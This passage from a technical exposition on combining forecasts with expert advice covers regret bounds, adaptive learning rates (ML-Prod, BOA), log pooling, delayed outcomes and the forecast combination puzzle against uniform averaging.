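Coin flips again give a lower bound. The $N$ experts, with $N$ even, form $N/2$ pairs. In each round, one member of a single active pair forecasts 1, the other forecasts 0, and all remaining experts forecast 1/2. If every pair has total weight $2/N$, dividing that weight between its two members lets the combination forecast any probability from $\frac12-\frac1N$ to $\frac12+\frac1N$ in that pair's rounds.

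The adversary assigns each pair a coin with a secret bias inside this interval and tosses it to set the outcomes. The forecaster has to learn $N/2$ separate biases, while some constant convex combination already matches all of them. After $n$ tosses of a nearly fair coin, an estimate of its probability has a mean squared error of about $1/(4n)$, and under squared loss this error adds directly to the expected regret. The first $N^2$ or so tosses reveal little beyond the known interval. Each pair is active for $2T/N$ rounds, so adding up the later errors over all pairs gives regret of roughly

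$$\frac N8\ln\frac{T}{N^3}$$

when $T$ is well above $N^3$. For a fixed number of experts, no algorithm can therefore avoid growth of order $N\ln T$. With two experts the leading term is $\frac14\ln T$, the same as Freund's optimal rate.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds on a range of 1, the lower bound on worst-case regret is only about 3, while the whole-simplex method guarantees regret of at most 39 with the mixable forecast $x^*$ and 132 with the weighted average.

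The coin argument gives no lower bound for larger pools, but a result from statistics does. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2017), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, study the best convex combination of fixed predictors when the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They give the optimal order of the expected excess loss on a new observation, and obtain the lower bound by what they call an easy modification of an earlier bound by Karim Lounici.

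Averaging the rules that an online algorithm used over $T$ rounds turns it into a predictor of this kind, with an expected excess loss of at most the expected regret divided by $T$. The worst-case regret against the oracle combination must therefore be at least of order

$$\min\Big\{N,\ \sqrt{T\ln\Big(1+\frac{N}{\sqrt T}\Big)},\ T\Big\}.$$

With fewer than about $\sqrt T$ experts, the minimum is $N$, without the factor $\ln T$ that the coin argument gives on long records. With more experts, the minimum is the square-root term, which matches the upper bound of Gerchinovitz and Yu. Worst-case regret for a large pool is therefore at least of order $\sqrt T$, even under squared loss.

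The hard case in Gerchinovitz and Yu's proof leads to a similar result. It uses only non-negative weights that sum to at most one, so adding an expert that always forecasts 0 and giving it the remaining weight makes the weights convex. Their argument then gives regret of at least order $N/\ln N$ after about $16N^2$ rounds. The regret stays at least that large if every later forecast and outcome is 0, because the oracle has no further loss.

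## What if the horizon and loss range are unknown, or outcomes arrive late?

The gradient trick's guarantee depends on a learning rate that the forecaster fixes before the first round, $\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. Setting this rate requires knowing the number of rounds $T$ and the bound $M$ on the linear losses. The guarantee has two terms, $\ln N/\eta$ and $\eta M^2T/2$. Only the second, which comes from reacting to each round, grows with $T$ and $M$, so more rounds or larger losses call for a lower rate.

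With ten experts and squared loss on a range of 1, $M=2$. A forecaster who plans for 1,000 rounds but continues to 10,000 has a regret bound of 746, compared with 429 if they had planned for 10,000. Planning for 100,000 rounds also gives a bound of 746 after 10,000. Planning for too few rounds gets worse with time, because with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ the bound per round never falls below $\eta M^2/2$, or 0.068 here.

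The earlier example, in which A always forecasts 1, B always forecasts −2 and the outcome is always 0, shows how a wrong learning rate affects the weights. The table gives the gradient trick's total squared loss after 100 rounds. For comparison, the uniform average has a total loss of 25.

| Learning rate | Total loss | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24 | creeps from 0.500 to 0.507 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | settles at 2/3 |
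| 10 | 198 | jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 |

A learning rate that is too low makes too little use of past data, and one that is too high can lead to far larger losses than not learning at all. The right rate also depends on the units. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies squared errors by 3.24, so with the same $\eta$ the weights respond 3.24 times as strongly.

### Restarting with a doubled horizon

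The simplest way to handle an unknown $T$ is to plan for one round, then two, then four and so on, restarting each time from uniform weights with the learning rate for that block length. Regret against fixed weights $q$ is the sum of the regrets in these blocks. The square roots of the block lengths form a geometric series, so the total bound is at most $\sqrt2/(\sqrt2-1)\approx3.41$ times the bound for a known $T$. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 429 to 1,316.

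The same trick works for an unknown loss range, as Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008) explain in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*. Whenever a loss exceeds the current estimate of the range, the forecaster doubles the estimate and restarts. This again raises the bound only by a constant factor.

Restarting is wasteful in practice because it discards the weights built up over earlier rounds. After 8,191 rounds, for example, the doubling scheme goes back to the uniform average. A smoother alternative, which Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors credit to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, gradually lowers the learning rate in proportion to $\frac1M\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ and keeps the same order of regret.

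Another option is to run several copies of the algorithm with different learning rates and always use the one with the smallest loss so far. This is follow the leader applied to learning rates, and Pfitzner and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee. They got better temperature forecasts from a rate that depends on the observed losses.

### A rate set from the observed variance

That rate comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz. To state it for the gradient trick, let $d_{i,t}$ be the excess loss of expert $i$, meaning its linear loss minus the weighted average of all the linear losses:

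$$d_{i,t}=g_{i,t}-\sum_j w_{j,t}\,g_{j,t}=\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)\,(x_{i,t}-\hat y_t).$$

The weighted average of $d_{i,t}^2$ is the variance of the linear losses in round $t$. Adding these variances up gives

$$S_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i w_{i,t}\,d_{i,t}^2.$$

The learning rate for round $t$ is then

$$\eta_t=\min\Big\{\frac1{E_{t-1}},\;1.07\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{S_{t-1}}}\Big\},$$

where $E_{t-1}$ is the largest gap between two experts' linear losses in any one round so far, rounded up to a power of two. The rate needs neither $T$ nor $M$. It stays high while the experts' losses are similar and falls as the differences add up.

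Let $E$ be the largest gap over the whole record. The regret against any constant weights is at most

$$4\sqrt{S_T\ln N}+4E\ln N+6E.$$

If the forecaster knows $E$ in advance, the last two terms shrink to $2E\ln N+E/2$. For ten experts and squared loss on a range of 1, $E$ is at most 2, so not knowing the range adds about 20 to the bound, however long the record is.

Not knowing $T$ and $E$ loosens the bound mainly through the first term. In the worst case, $S_T=E^2T/4$ and the first term is 2.8 times the best bound for a fixed rate. After 10,000 rounds, the full bound is 637, compared with 215 for a forecaster who knew $T$ and $E$.

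But ordinary data are rarely that bad. For squared loss, the variance in a round equals four times the combined forecast's squared error times the weighted variance of the experts' forecasts. If the combined forecast is off by 0.1 in every round and the experts' forecasts have a weighted standard deviation of 0.1, then $S_T$ is 4 after 10,000 rounds instead of 10,000. The bound falls to 43, and most of that comes from the terms in $E$.

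### A separate learning rate for each expert

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call a bound second-order when its main term depends on a sum of squared losses or loss differences. The bound above is the same for every expert, and Gaillard and colleagues object that it ignores how much harder some experts are to compete with than others. An erratic expert that keeps some weight raises $S_T$ and lowers the learning rate for all the others.

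Their solution is to give each expert its own rate $\eta_i$ and its own sum of squares,

$$V_i=\sum_{t=1}^T d_{i,t}^2.$$

The first of their two algorithms, ML-Prod, stores a number $v_i$ for each expert, starting from $1/N$. After each round it multiplies $v_i$ by $1-\eta_i d_{i,t}$, and it weights each expert in proportion to $\eta_iv_i$.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The weighted average of the excess losses is zero in every round, so the updates leave the sum of the $v_i$ at 1, and no single $v_i$ can exceed 1. If every $\eta_i|d_{i,t}|$ is at most one half, the inequality $\ln(1+z)\ge z-z^2$ gives

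$$0\ge\ln v_i\ge-\ln N-\eta_i\sum_{t=1}^T d_{i,t}-\eta_i^2V_i.$$

Since $-\sum_t d_{i,t}$ is the linear regret against expert $i$, that regret is at most $\ln N/\eta_i+\eta_iV_i$. Averaging over experts with weights $q_i$ and applying the convexity inequality extends the result to mixtures. With the best choice of each $\eta_i$,

$$L_T-L_T(q)\le2\sum_i q_i\sqrt{V_i\ln N}.$$

The best learning rate $\eta_i$ depends on the sum of squares $V_i$, which is known only at the end. Doubling tricks would have to track $N$ such sums at once and would multiply the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{N\ln T}$. Gaillard and colleagues instead let each rate fall as its own sum grows, which multiplies the bound by a factor of order only $\ln\ln T$.

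Their second algorithm, ML-Poly, sets weights in proportion to positive regret. It uses the rate $1/(1+V_i)$, with $V_i$ computed over the rounds so far. Its analysis is simpler, but its bound grows faster with $N$.

### Bernstein Online Aggregation

Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, keeps the exponential form of the weights and adds a penalty for squared excess losses. The French weather service has used this method, BOA, operationally for several years. In the version that Pfitzner and colleagues describe, combined with the gradient trick, each expert starts with $V_{i,0}=0$ and a penalised loss $\Lambda_{i,0}=0$. After each round the algorithm computes, for every expert:

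1. the excess loss $d_{i,t}=\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)(x_{i,t}-\hat y_t)$;
2. the sum of squares $V_{i,t}=V_{i,t-1}+d_{i,t}^2$;
3. the learning rate $\eta_{i,t}=1/\sqrt{2.2\,V_{i,t}}$, or zero if $V_{i,t}$ is zero;
4. the penalised loss $\Lambda_{i,t}=\Lambda_{i,t-1}+d_{i,t}+\eta_{i,t}\,d_{i,t}^2$;
5. the new weight

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,1}\,\eta_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta_{i,t}\Lambda_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,1}\,\eta_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta_{j,t}\Lambda_{j,t}}}.$$

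The squared term in step 4 counts against an expert whose loss is far from the combination's in either direction, which steadies the weights.

In the A/B example, the weight on A goes 0.500, 0.794, 0.698, 0.660, 0.669 and settles at 2/3. The total loss is 0.41, almost as low as the 0.36 that the gradient trick achieved with a well-chosen rate. Multiplying all forecasts and outcomes by ten would leave BOA's weights unchanged, but the gradient trick's weights with $\eta=0.1$ would fluctuate as they do in the last row of the first table.

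The next table compares the main terms of the bounds against constant weights $q$, leaving out constants and factors of order $\ln\ln T$.

| Method | Main term | Needs the loss range in advance |
|---|---|---|
| EWA with the variance-based rate | $\sqrt{S_T\ln N}$ | no |
| ML-Prod | $\sum_i q_i\sqrt{V_i\ln N}$ | yes |
| ML-Poly | $\sum_i q_i\sqrt{V_i\,N\ln T}$ | yes |
| BOA | $\sum_i q_i\sqrt{V_i\ln N}$ | no |

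The BOA entry refers to Wintenberger's 2014 version, whose rate contains $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Pfitzner and colleagues state the bound for the simpler version above as a multiple of $\sum_i q_i\sqrt{2.2\,V_i}$, treating $N$ as fixed.

Going from 10 experts to 100 raises $\sqrt{\ln N}$ by 41% but more than triples $\sqrt N$. The constants narrow this difference for small pools. For losses between 0 and 1 and 1,000 rounds, Gaillard and colleagues' full formulas give:

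| | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Prod | $6.4\sqrt{1+V_i}+19$ | $8.8\sqrt{1+V_i}+38$ |
| ML-Poly | $8.9\sqrt{1+V_i}$ | $28.1\sqrt{1+V_i}$ |

With ten experts, ML-Poly therefore has the smaller bound as long as $V_i$ is below about 57.

Separate learning rates can also weaken the regret bound. With a single rate, the bound against $q$ includes the relative entropy of $q$ with respect to the initial weights, which can be far below $\ln N$. The proofs for separate rates have $\ln N$ in place of this term. Wintenberger left open whether this can be avoided.

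### When are second-order bounds small?

For squared loss,

$$V_i=4\sum_{t=1}^T(\hat y_t-y_t)^2\,(x_{i,t}-\hat y_t)^2,$$

so a round adds little if the combined forecast was accurate or if expert $i$ forecast nearly the same value as the combination.

The bound stays small when the algorithm's forecasts are accurate, regardless of what the experts predict. When the loss range is 1, $V_i$ is at most four times the algorithm's total loss $L_T$. If the oracle combination has zero loss, the inequality for ML-Prod with the best rates becomes $L_T\le4\sqrt{L_T\ln N}$, so $L_T$ is at most $16\ln N$, or about 37 for ten experts, regardless of the number of rounds.

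A stable best expert also helps, because as its weight approaches 1, the combined forecast approaches its forecast and its $V_i$ almost stops growing, even if the outcomes remain noisy. Gaillard and colleagues show that only the rounds in which the expert did worse than the algorithm affect the order of the bound. If there are no such rounds, the regret against that expert is bounded by a constant.

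When the oracle combination mixes several experts, those experts keep disagreeing with the combined forecast, and its errors do not vanish on noisy data. The experts' $V_i$ therefore generally grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound is still of order $\sqrt T$, although it may be many times smaller than the worst case.

### What independent data add

Results for independent, identically distributed losses show the same contrast. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and one expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least $\alpha$ in each round. Gaillard and colleagues prove that the expected regret against this expert stays below a constant of order $\ln N/\alpha$ for any $T$.

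The proof uses the total weight $s$ that the algorithm gives to experts other than the best one over the whole record. Each unit of this weight adds at least $\alpha$ to the expected regret, for a total of at least $\alpha s$. But $V_i$ for the best expert is at most about $s$, so the regret is also at most $2\sqrt{s\ln N}$. Both bounds can hold only if $s\le4\ln N/\alpha^2$, which limits the regret to $4\ln N/\alpha$. With ten experts and $\alpha=0.1$, this limit is 92. EWA's worst-case bound exceeds 92 only after about 7,400 rounds.

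The gradient trick does not extend the theorem to the oracle combination. The linear losses depend on the algorithm's own forecasts, so they are not independent even when the data are. Also, all experts with positive weight in the best mixture have the same expected linear loss, so there is no gap $\alpha$.

Wintenberger's results for BOA have the same limit. He averages the rules that BOA used over $T$ rounds and applies the averaged rule to a new observation. For losses that curve like the squared loss, this rule's expected loss exceeds the best expert's by order $\ln N/T$, with high probability. Ordinary exponential weights achieve this rate only on average over possible samples. Against the best convex combination, BOA's rate is $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, which no method can improve on when $N$ exceeds $\sqrt T$.

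Weather and demand are not independent from one day to the next. *Stochastic Online Convex Optimization* (Wintenberger, 2021) allows for such dependence, and for data that change over time, by comparing expected losses given everything known so far. The loss must be curved enough on average, in a sense close to exp-concavity. BOA's regret against the best expert is then of order $\ln(N\ln T)$ with high probability. For logarithmic regret against all constant mixtures, Wintenberger uses the online Newton step, and the bound is again proportional to $N\ln T$.

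### Losses without a known cap

BOA and the variance-based rate do not need the loss range in advance, but their bounds still contain the largest excess loss or gap that occurs. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2025), in *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss*, make the role of the largest loss explicit. They run exponential weights on the experts' own squared losses, with a learning rate that falls whenever a larger error or a wider disagreement among the experts appears. For any number of rounds,

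$$L_T-\min_iL_T(\delta_i)\le4\,(2\ln N+1)\,\max_{i,t}\ell_t(\delta_i).$$

Squared loss is exp-concave only on a bounded range, so the proof replaces any outcome outside the range seen so far with the nearest point in that range. This never increases an expert's loss. Using the real outcome instead of the replacement adds at most the increase in the squared range to the algorithm's loss, and these increases add up to no more than the final squared range.

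With ten experts, the factor is 22. If the worst forecast in a temperature record missed by 10 °C, the regret is at most 2,242, or about 3.1 per round over two years of daily forecasts. A single forecast that missed by 30 °C would multiply the bound by nine. The bound applies only to regret against the best expert, so regret against the oracle combination can still grow in proportion to $T$.

### Log loss and the logarithmic pool

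For log loss, universal portfolios compete with the best weighted average of the experts' probabilities without any cap. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study another way of combining probabilities, the logarithmic pool. If expert $i$ gives outcome $j$ the probability $p_{i,j}$, the pool with convex weights $q$ gives it

$$p_j(q)=\frac{\prod_i p_{i,j}^{\,q_i}}{\sum_k\prod_i p_{i,k}^{\,q_i}}.$$

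For a yes/no event, logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. If one expert forecasts 0.1% and another 50%, the equally weighted logarithmic pool is 3%, whereas the ordinary average is 25%. The logarithmic pool gives confident forecasts more influence, so its log loss can be large when they are wrong.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that a single round can give any algorithm that uses logarithmic pooling a large regret that it cannot reduce later. Suppose the algorithm gives expert A at least half the weight. A then assigns probability $e^{-T}$ to the outcome that occurs, and B assigns 1/2. The logarithmic pool's loss is at least about $T/2$, while B's is 0.69. If B's forecasts are perfect from then on, B loses nothing more, so the difference between their total losses cannot shrink. An equally weighted ordinary average would have lost at most 1.39 in that round.

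They therefore restrict the adversary to calibrated experts. An expert is calibrated if, whenever it states a probability of 10%, the event has a 10% chance given that forecast. The adversary still controls how the experts' forecasts depend on one another, but calibration ensures that an expert who calls an outcome almost impossible is almost always right. Their algorithm's expected regret against the best constant logarithmic pool is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. The bound grows at least as fast as $N^{1.25}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln N}$ of exponential weights.

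This benchmark differs from the oracle combination because a logarithmic pool is generally not a convex combination of the forecasts. The algorithm must also choose its weights before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise it could choose weights in each round that make the pool match an ordinary average.

Calibration is a strong assumption to make about experts, whom the rest of the theory treats as black boxes. The guarantee still holds under a weaker condition, that no expert understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Raw weather ensembles may not meet even this condition. Pfitzner and colleagues note that the ensembles' spread is typically too narrow, and an outcome outside an ensemble's range may have received a probability near zero.

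### Outcomes that arrive late

So far we have assumed that each outcome arrives before the next forecast is due. But a three-day temperature forecast issued on Monday can't be scored until Thursday, after Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts have gone out. The longest lead time in Pfitzner and colleagues' data is 84 hours, so with one run a day, three more forecasts go out before the first outcome is known.

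Let $D$ be the number of rounds between issuing a forecast and seeing its outcome, with $D=1$ for the ordinary protocol. A simple solution is to run $D$ separate copies of the algorithm and use them in turn. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2018) describes this method, which goes back to Weinberger and Ordentlich. For three-day forecasts, the first copy handles Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on. Each copy receives the outcome of its previous forecast before issuing its next one, so the ordinary guarantee applies to it.

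The total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. For an exp-concave loss, the bound on regret against the best expert rises from $\ln N/\eta$ to $D\ln N/\eta$. For ten experts and squared loss on a range of 1, a three-day delay raises the bound from 4.6 to 13.8. Korotin and his co-authors prove that copying an optimal one-step algorithm in this way is optimal in the worst case.

Against the oracle combination, each copy of the gradient trick runs for $T/D$ rounds, so the bound becomes

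$$D\cdot M\sqrt{\frac{2T\ln N}{D}}=M\sqrt{2DT\ln N}.$$

Delay multiplies a square-root bound by $\sqrt D$, but it multiplies a logarithmic bound by almost $D$. This can change which method has the better guarantee. The table assumes five experts, 1,000 rounds and squared loss on a range of 1. For the gradient trick it uses the tighter version of the bound, which is half the formula above:

| | No delay | Three-day delay |
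|---|---|---|
| Gradient trick | 57 | 98 |
| Exponential weights on the whole simplex | 47 | 114 |

Separate copies use the data poorly because each learns from only one outcome in $D$ and shares nothing with the others. Korotin and his co-authors consider a single copy more practical. It updates exponential weights as each outcome arrives, so its weights are always $D-1$ rounds out of date. At a low learning rate the weights change little in that time, and the proof balances the error from outdated weights against the extra loss from learning slowly. The bound against the best expert is of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, compared with a constant for separate copies. Because the proof bounds the effect of outdated weights crudely, expert by expert, the two bounds are a poor guide to which version forecasts better on ordinary data.

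## How does learned weighting differ from uniform averaging?

The uniform average does not use past data, so an unlucky run of outcomes cannot distort its weights. For the same reason, it has no guarantee against the oracle combination. Suppose the outcome is always 0, expert A always forecasts 0 and expert B always forecasts 1. The uniform average forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.25 per round under squared loss, while the oracle combination puts all its weight on A and loses nothing. The regret therefore grows linearly, reaching $T/4$ after $T$ rounds. With one expert like A and nine like B, it is $0.81\,T$.

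Learned weights usually start out uniform and then adapt to the data. With $\eta=0.1$, the gradient trick loses 3.3 over the first 100 rounds of the two-expert example, and its total loss never exceeds about 3.5. The uniform average loses 25 over the same 100 rounds. However, learned weights react to noise as well as to real differences between the experts, and on many real datasets the harm from this has outweighed the benefit of adapting.

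### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the error variance of a combined forecast. These "optimal" weights sum to one but may be negative. According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), Bates and Granger already noticed that a simple average often beats estimated versions of these weights.

Stock and Watson (2004) named the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They combined quarterly forecasts of economic growth for 1959–1999, using up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those whose weights reacted least to recent performance, even though the individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries.

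*Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites further evidence that only a few combination methods beat the simple average for growth and unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. It also cites a 2015 review of 32 papers, which concluded that complexity harmed accuracy in most cases.

### A variance calculation for two experts

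The usual explanation is estimation error. Take two unbiased experts whose errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $c$. With weight $w$ on the first expert, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)c.$$

Let $D=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c$, which is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Completing the square gives

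$$V(w)=V^*+D\,(w-w^*)^2,\qquad w^*=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}{2D},$$

where $V^*$ is the smallest possible variance. Equal weights therefore cost $D(w^*-\frac12)^2$ more than the optimum.

A forecaster who does not know $w^*$ has to estimate it from $T$ past rounds. If the estimate $\hat w$ is right on average and independent of the next errors, it adds $D\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)$ to the variance. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) derive this term in *The forecast combination puzzle* and show that the combination can become biased when the weights and the forecasts depend on the same data. Estimated weights thus beat equal weights only if the standard error of $\hat w$ is smaller than the distance from $w^*$ to $\frac12$.

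For weights fitted by least squares, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)$ is about $V^*/(TD)$, so estimation adds about $V^*/T$. Equal weights cost more than this once

$$T>\frac{4(\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2-c^2)}{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)^2}.$$

The table sets the first expert's typical error to 1 and the correlation between the two experts' errors to 0.5.

| Second expert's typical error | Optimal weight on the first | Variance, optimal weights | Variance, equal weights | Rounds needed before estimation pays |
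|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 315 |
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 82 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.871 | 0.910 | 22 |
| 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.998 | 11 |

If the second expert's typical error is only 5% larger than the first's, estimated weights need 315 rounds to outperform uniform averaging, or almost 80 years of quarterly data. Even then, the possible gain is only 0.3% of the variance.

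Claeskens and colleagues ran a million simulations for each of several artificial time series, estimating the weight from 30 observations. When the two experts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights, close to the $1/30$ that the formula gives. When one expert's error variance was more than twice the other's, the estimated weights lowered it by about 15% compared with equal weights.

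They also tried a simpler weight that uses the two estimated variances and ignores the covariance. It lost at most about 1% when the forecasts were equally accurate and captured nearly all of the 15% gain in the other case. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, had recommended ignoring the covariances for this reason. Smith and Wallis also re-examined one of Stock and Watson's examples and found that the advantage of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

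### Why similar experts make the problem worse

With $N$ experts, least squares estimates $N-1$ free weights, and the added variance rises to about $(N-1)V^*/T$. Elliott and Liao compare this added variance with the reduction from optimal weights. Estimating the weights improves on equal weights only if the error variance under equal weights is more than a fraction $(N-1)/T$ above the optimum. For ten experts and 40 quarters, that fraction is 22.5%.

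Gains of that size are rare among professional forecasters. Elliott and Liao studied forecasts of US economic growth from 1968 to 2019, using all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common. Optimal weights always beat the average on the data used to fit them, as they must. Out of sample, the average won in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were positively correlated even after Elliott and Liao removed an estimate of the shock common to all forecasters.

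Equal weights can also be exactly optimal when the experts are not interchangeable. This happens whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. Each expert's error then has the same covariance with the error of the uniform average, so no expert meets the earlier condition for gaining weight. For forecasts of whole distributions, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when experts perform equally well on average, the best constant weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement among them.

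Unrestricted estimation of the weights can add a lot of error when the pool is large. Lee and Lee combined 119 forecasts of five monthly US economic series, using 480 months to estimate the weights. By the formula, least squares should have a squared error at least 25% above the optimum. Its actual squared error was 14% to 106% higher than the simple average's.

Starting from the simple average and adding small corrections only where these reduced past errors worked better. One version, a form of boosting, beat the average by 1.5% to 13% on all five series when forecasting one month ahead. Three months ahead, the advantage had mostly disappeared. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes the underlying compromise. Equal weights have no estimation variance but do not use what the data show about the experts, so weights between the equal and the estimated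 ones can beat both. A low learning rate has a similar effect in an online algorithm that starts from uniform weights.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds structural breaks to estimation error as an explanation, since weights fitted to data from before a break may not suit the conditions after it. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests for comparing combinations have little power, so they often fail to detect a real advantage of estimated weights. Low power may explain why many studies found no significant difference, but it cannot explain estimated weights producing twice the squared error of the simple average.

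### Why regret bounds are compatible with the puzzle

A regret bound against the oracle combination guarantees a win over the uniform average only when

$$L_T(u)-\min_{q\in\Delta}L_T(q)$$

is larger than the bound. On short records with similar experts, this difference is far smaller than any worst-case bound, and the uniform average can easily win without violating the theory.

Suppose ten experts forecast a quantity between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is 0.020 for the uniform average and 0.018 for the oracle combination. The possible gain from learning the weights is 0.002 per round, or 0.08 over 40 quarters. The tighter regret bound for the gradient trick is 13.6 over the same period, and the total gain exceeds this bound only after about 1.15 million rounds. With exponential weights on the whole simplex, the gain exceeds the regret bound after about 85,000 rounds, or nearly ten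 years of hourly forecasts.

Learned weights outperform equal weights much sooner if the experts are unbiased and their error covariance is stable, which the regret bounds do not assume. The relative gain here is 11%, so under these assumptions Elliott and Liao's formula implies that weights estimated from about 81 rounds already give a better next forecast than equal weights.

The extra loss from learning the weights nevertheless grows at the same rate in both approaches. If estimation adds $(N-1)V^*/t$ to the loss in round $t$, it adds about $(N-1)V^*\ln T$ over $T$ rounds. This has the same order, $N\ln T$, as the best possible regret for squared loss with few experts.

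### What does learning cost if equal weights were right all along?

The relative-entropy bound also covers this case. When the algorithm starts from uniform weights $u$ and the benchmark is $u$ itself, the relative entropy is zero, and only the cost of reacting to each round remains:

$$L_T-L_T(u)\le\frac{\eta M^2T}{2}.$$

A smaller learning rate therefore gives better protection against falling behind the uniform average, but it weakens the guarantee against the oracle combination, because that guarantee contains the term $\ln N/\eta$. The table shows both guarantees for ten experts, 10,000 rounds and squared loss on a range of 1, using the tighter calculation, in which the linear losses differ by at most 2.

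| Learning rate | Bound on regret against the uniform average | Bound on regret against the oracle combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 107 | 215 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 1,161 |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 11,514 |

The last oracle bound is useless because no forecaster can lose more than 10,000 in total.

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues show in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that learned weighting can do worse than the uniform average. In their example, the first expert's losses alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and the second's alternate starting with 1. After an even number of rounds, both experts and their average have a total loss equal to half the number of rounds. The paper uses gains instead of losses, but the argument is the same.

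EWA starts each pair of rounds with equal weights. After the first round, it moves weight towards the expert that did better, which then does worse in the second. This shift adds about $\eta/4$ to its loss per pair, or $\eta T/8$ in total, which is also the upper bound for losses between 0 and 1. With the usual learning rate and 10,000 rounds, EWA's total loss is about 29 higher than that of the uniform average.

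Even-Dar and colleagues prove that no choice of learning rate avoids the trade-off. Their result applies to two experts whose losses are 0 or 1, and to every algorithm that sets the weights using only the difference between the experts' total losses. For any such algorithm, the worst-case regret against the best expert times the worst-case regret against the average is at least of order $T$.

The proof uses two sequences. In one, the first expert is always better, and the algorithm takes $r$ rounds to raise that expert's weight from at most 1/2 to 2/3. Until then, its loss exceeds the best expert's by at least 1/3 per round, so its regret is at least $r/3$. At least one of those rounds must raise the weight by $1/(6r)$ or more.

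The other sequence brings the algorithm to exactly that point and then alternates the losses. Over each pair of alternating rounds, the algorithm's loss exceeds that of the average by at least $1/(6r)$, for a total excess of order $T/r$. An algorithm that learns quickly has a small $r$ and therefore a large excess loss on the alternating sequence, while one that learns slowly does poorly on the first sequence.

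Adding the uniform average to the pool as one more expert does not help. To keep regret against the average constant, EWA would need to give the average nearly all the initial weight and use a learning rate of order $1/T$, and regret against the original experts could then grow in proportion to $T$.

### An algorithm with constant regret against the uniform average

Algorithms that use more than the difference in total losses can do better, but they still face a trade-off between the two regrets. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best expert must, on some sequence, have regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the average. If its regret against the best expert is at most $\frac1{10}\sqrt{T\log T}$, its worst-case regret against the average still grows at least as fast as a small power of $T$. An algorithm with constant regret against the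 average must therefore, for large $T$, have worst-case regret above $\frac1{10}\sqrt{T\log T}$ against the best expert, slightly more than the usual order $\sqrt T$.

Their algorithm, PhasedAggression, comes close to this limit. It takes an ordinary algorithm whose regret against the best expert is at most $R$, and a fixed weight vector $q$ that the forecaster wants to protect, such as the uniform weights. It then works in phases:

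1. In phase $k$, it gives a share $2^{k-1}/R$ to the ordinary algorithm's weights and the rest to $q$.
2. The phase ends when the best expert has beaten $q$ by $2R$ within that phase.
3. The ordinary algorithm restarts from its initial weights, and its share doubles.
4. After about $\log_2 R$ phases, the ordinary algorithm takes over completely.

The forecaster thus departs from $q$ only as evidence accumulates that a single expert is much better. During phase $k$, PhasedAggression can fall behind $q$ by at most $2^{k-1}$, because only a share $2^{k-1}/R$ of the weight is at risk and the ordinary algorithm's regret is at most $R$. When a phase ends, the ordinary algorithm is within $R$ of the best expert and so at least $R$ ahead of $q$, which puts PhasedAggression at least $2^{k-1}$ ahead for that phase. The leads from earlier phases add up to at least

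$$1+2+\dots+2^{k-2}=2^{k-1}-1,$$

so the total regret against $q$ never exceeds 1. Regret against the best expert is at most $2R(\log_2R+1)$.

These guarantees concern the weighted average of the experts' losses, which can be far higher than the loss of the averaged forecast. In the earlier example with forecasts of 1 and −2, the two losses are 2.5 and 0.25 per round. An algorithm could therefore have constant regret against the average loss and still have a much higher loss than the averaged forecast.

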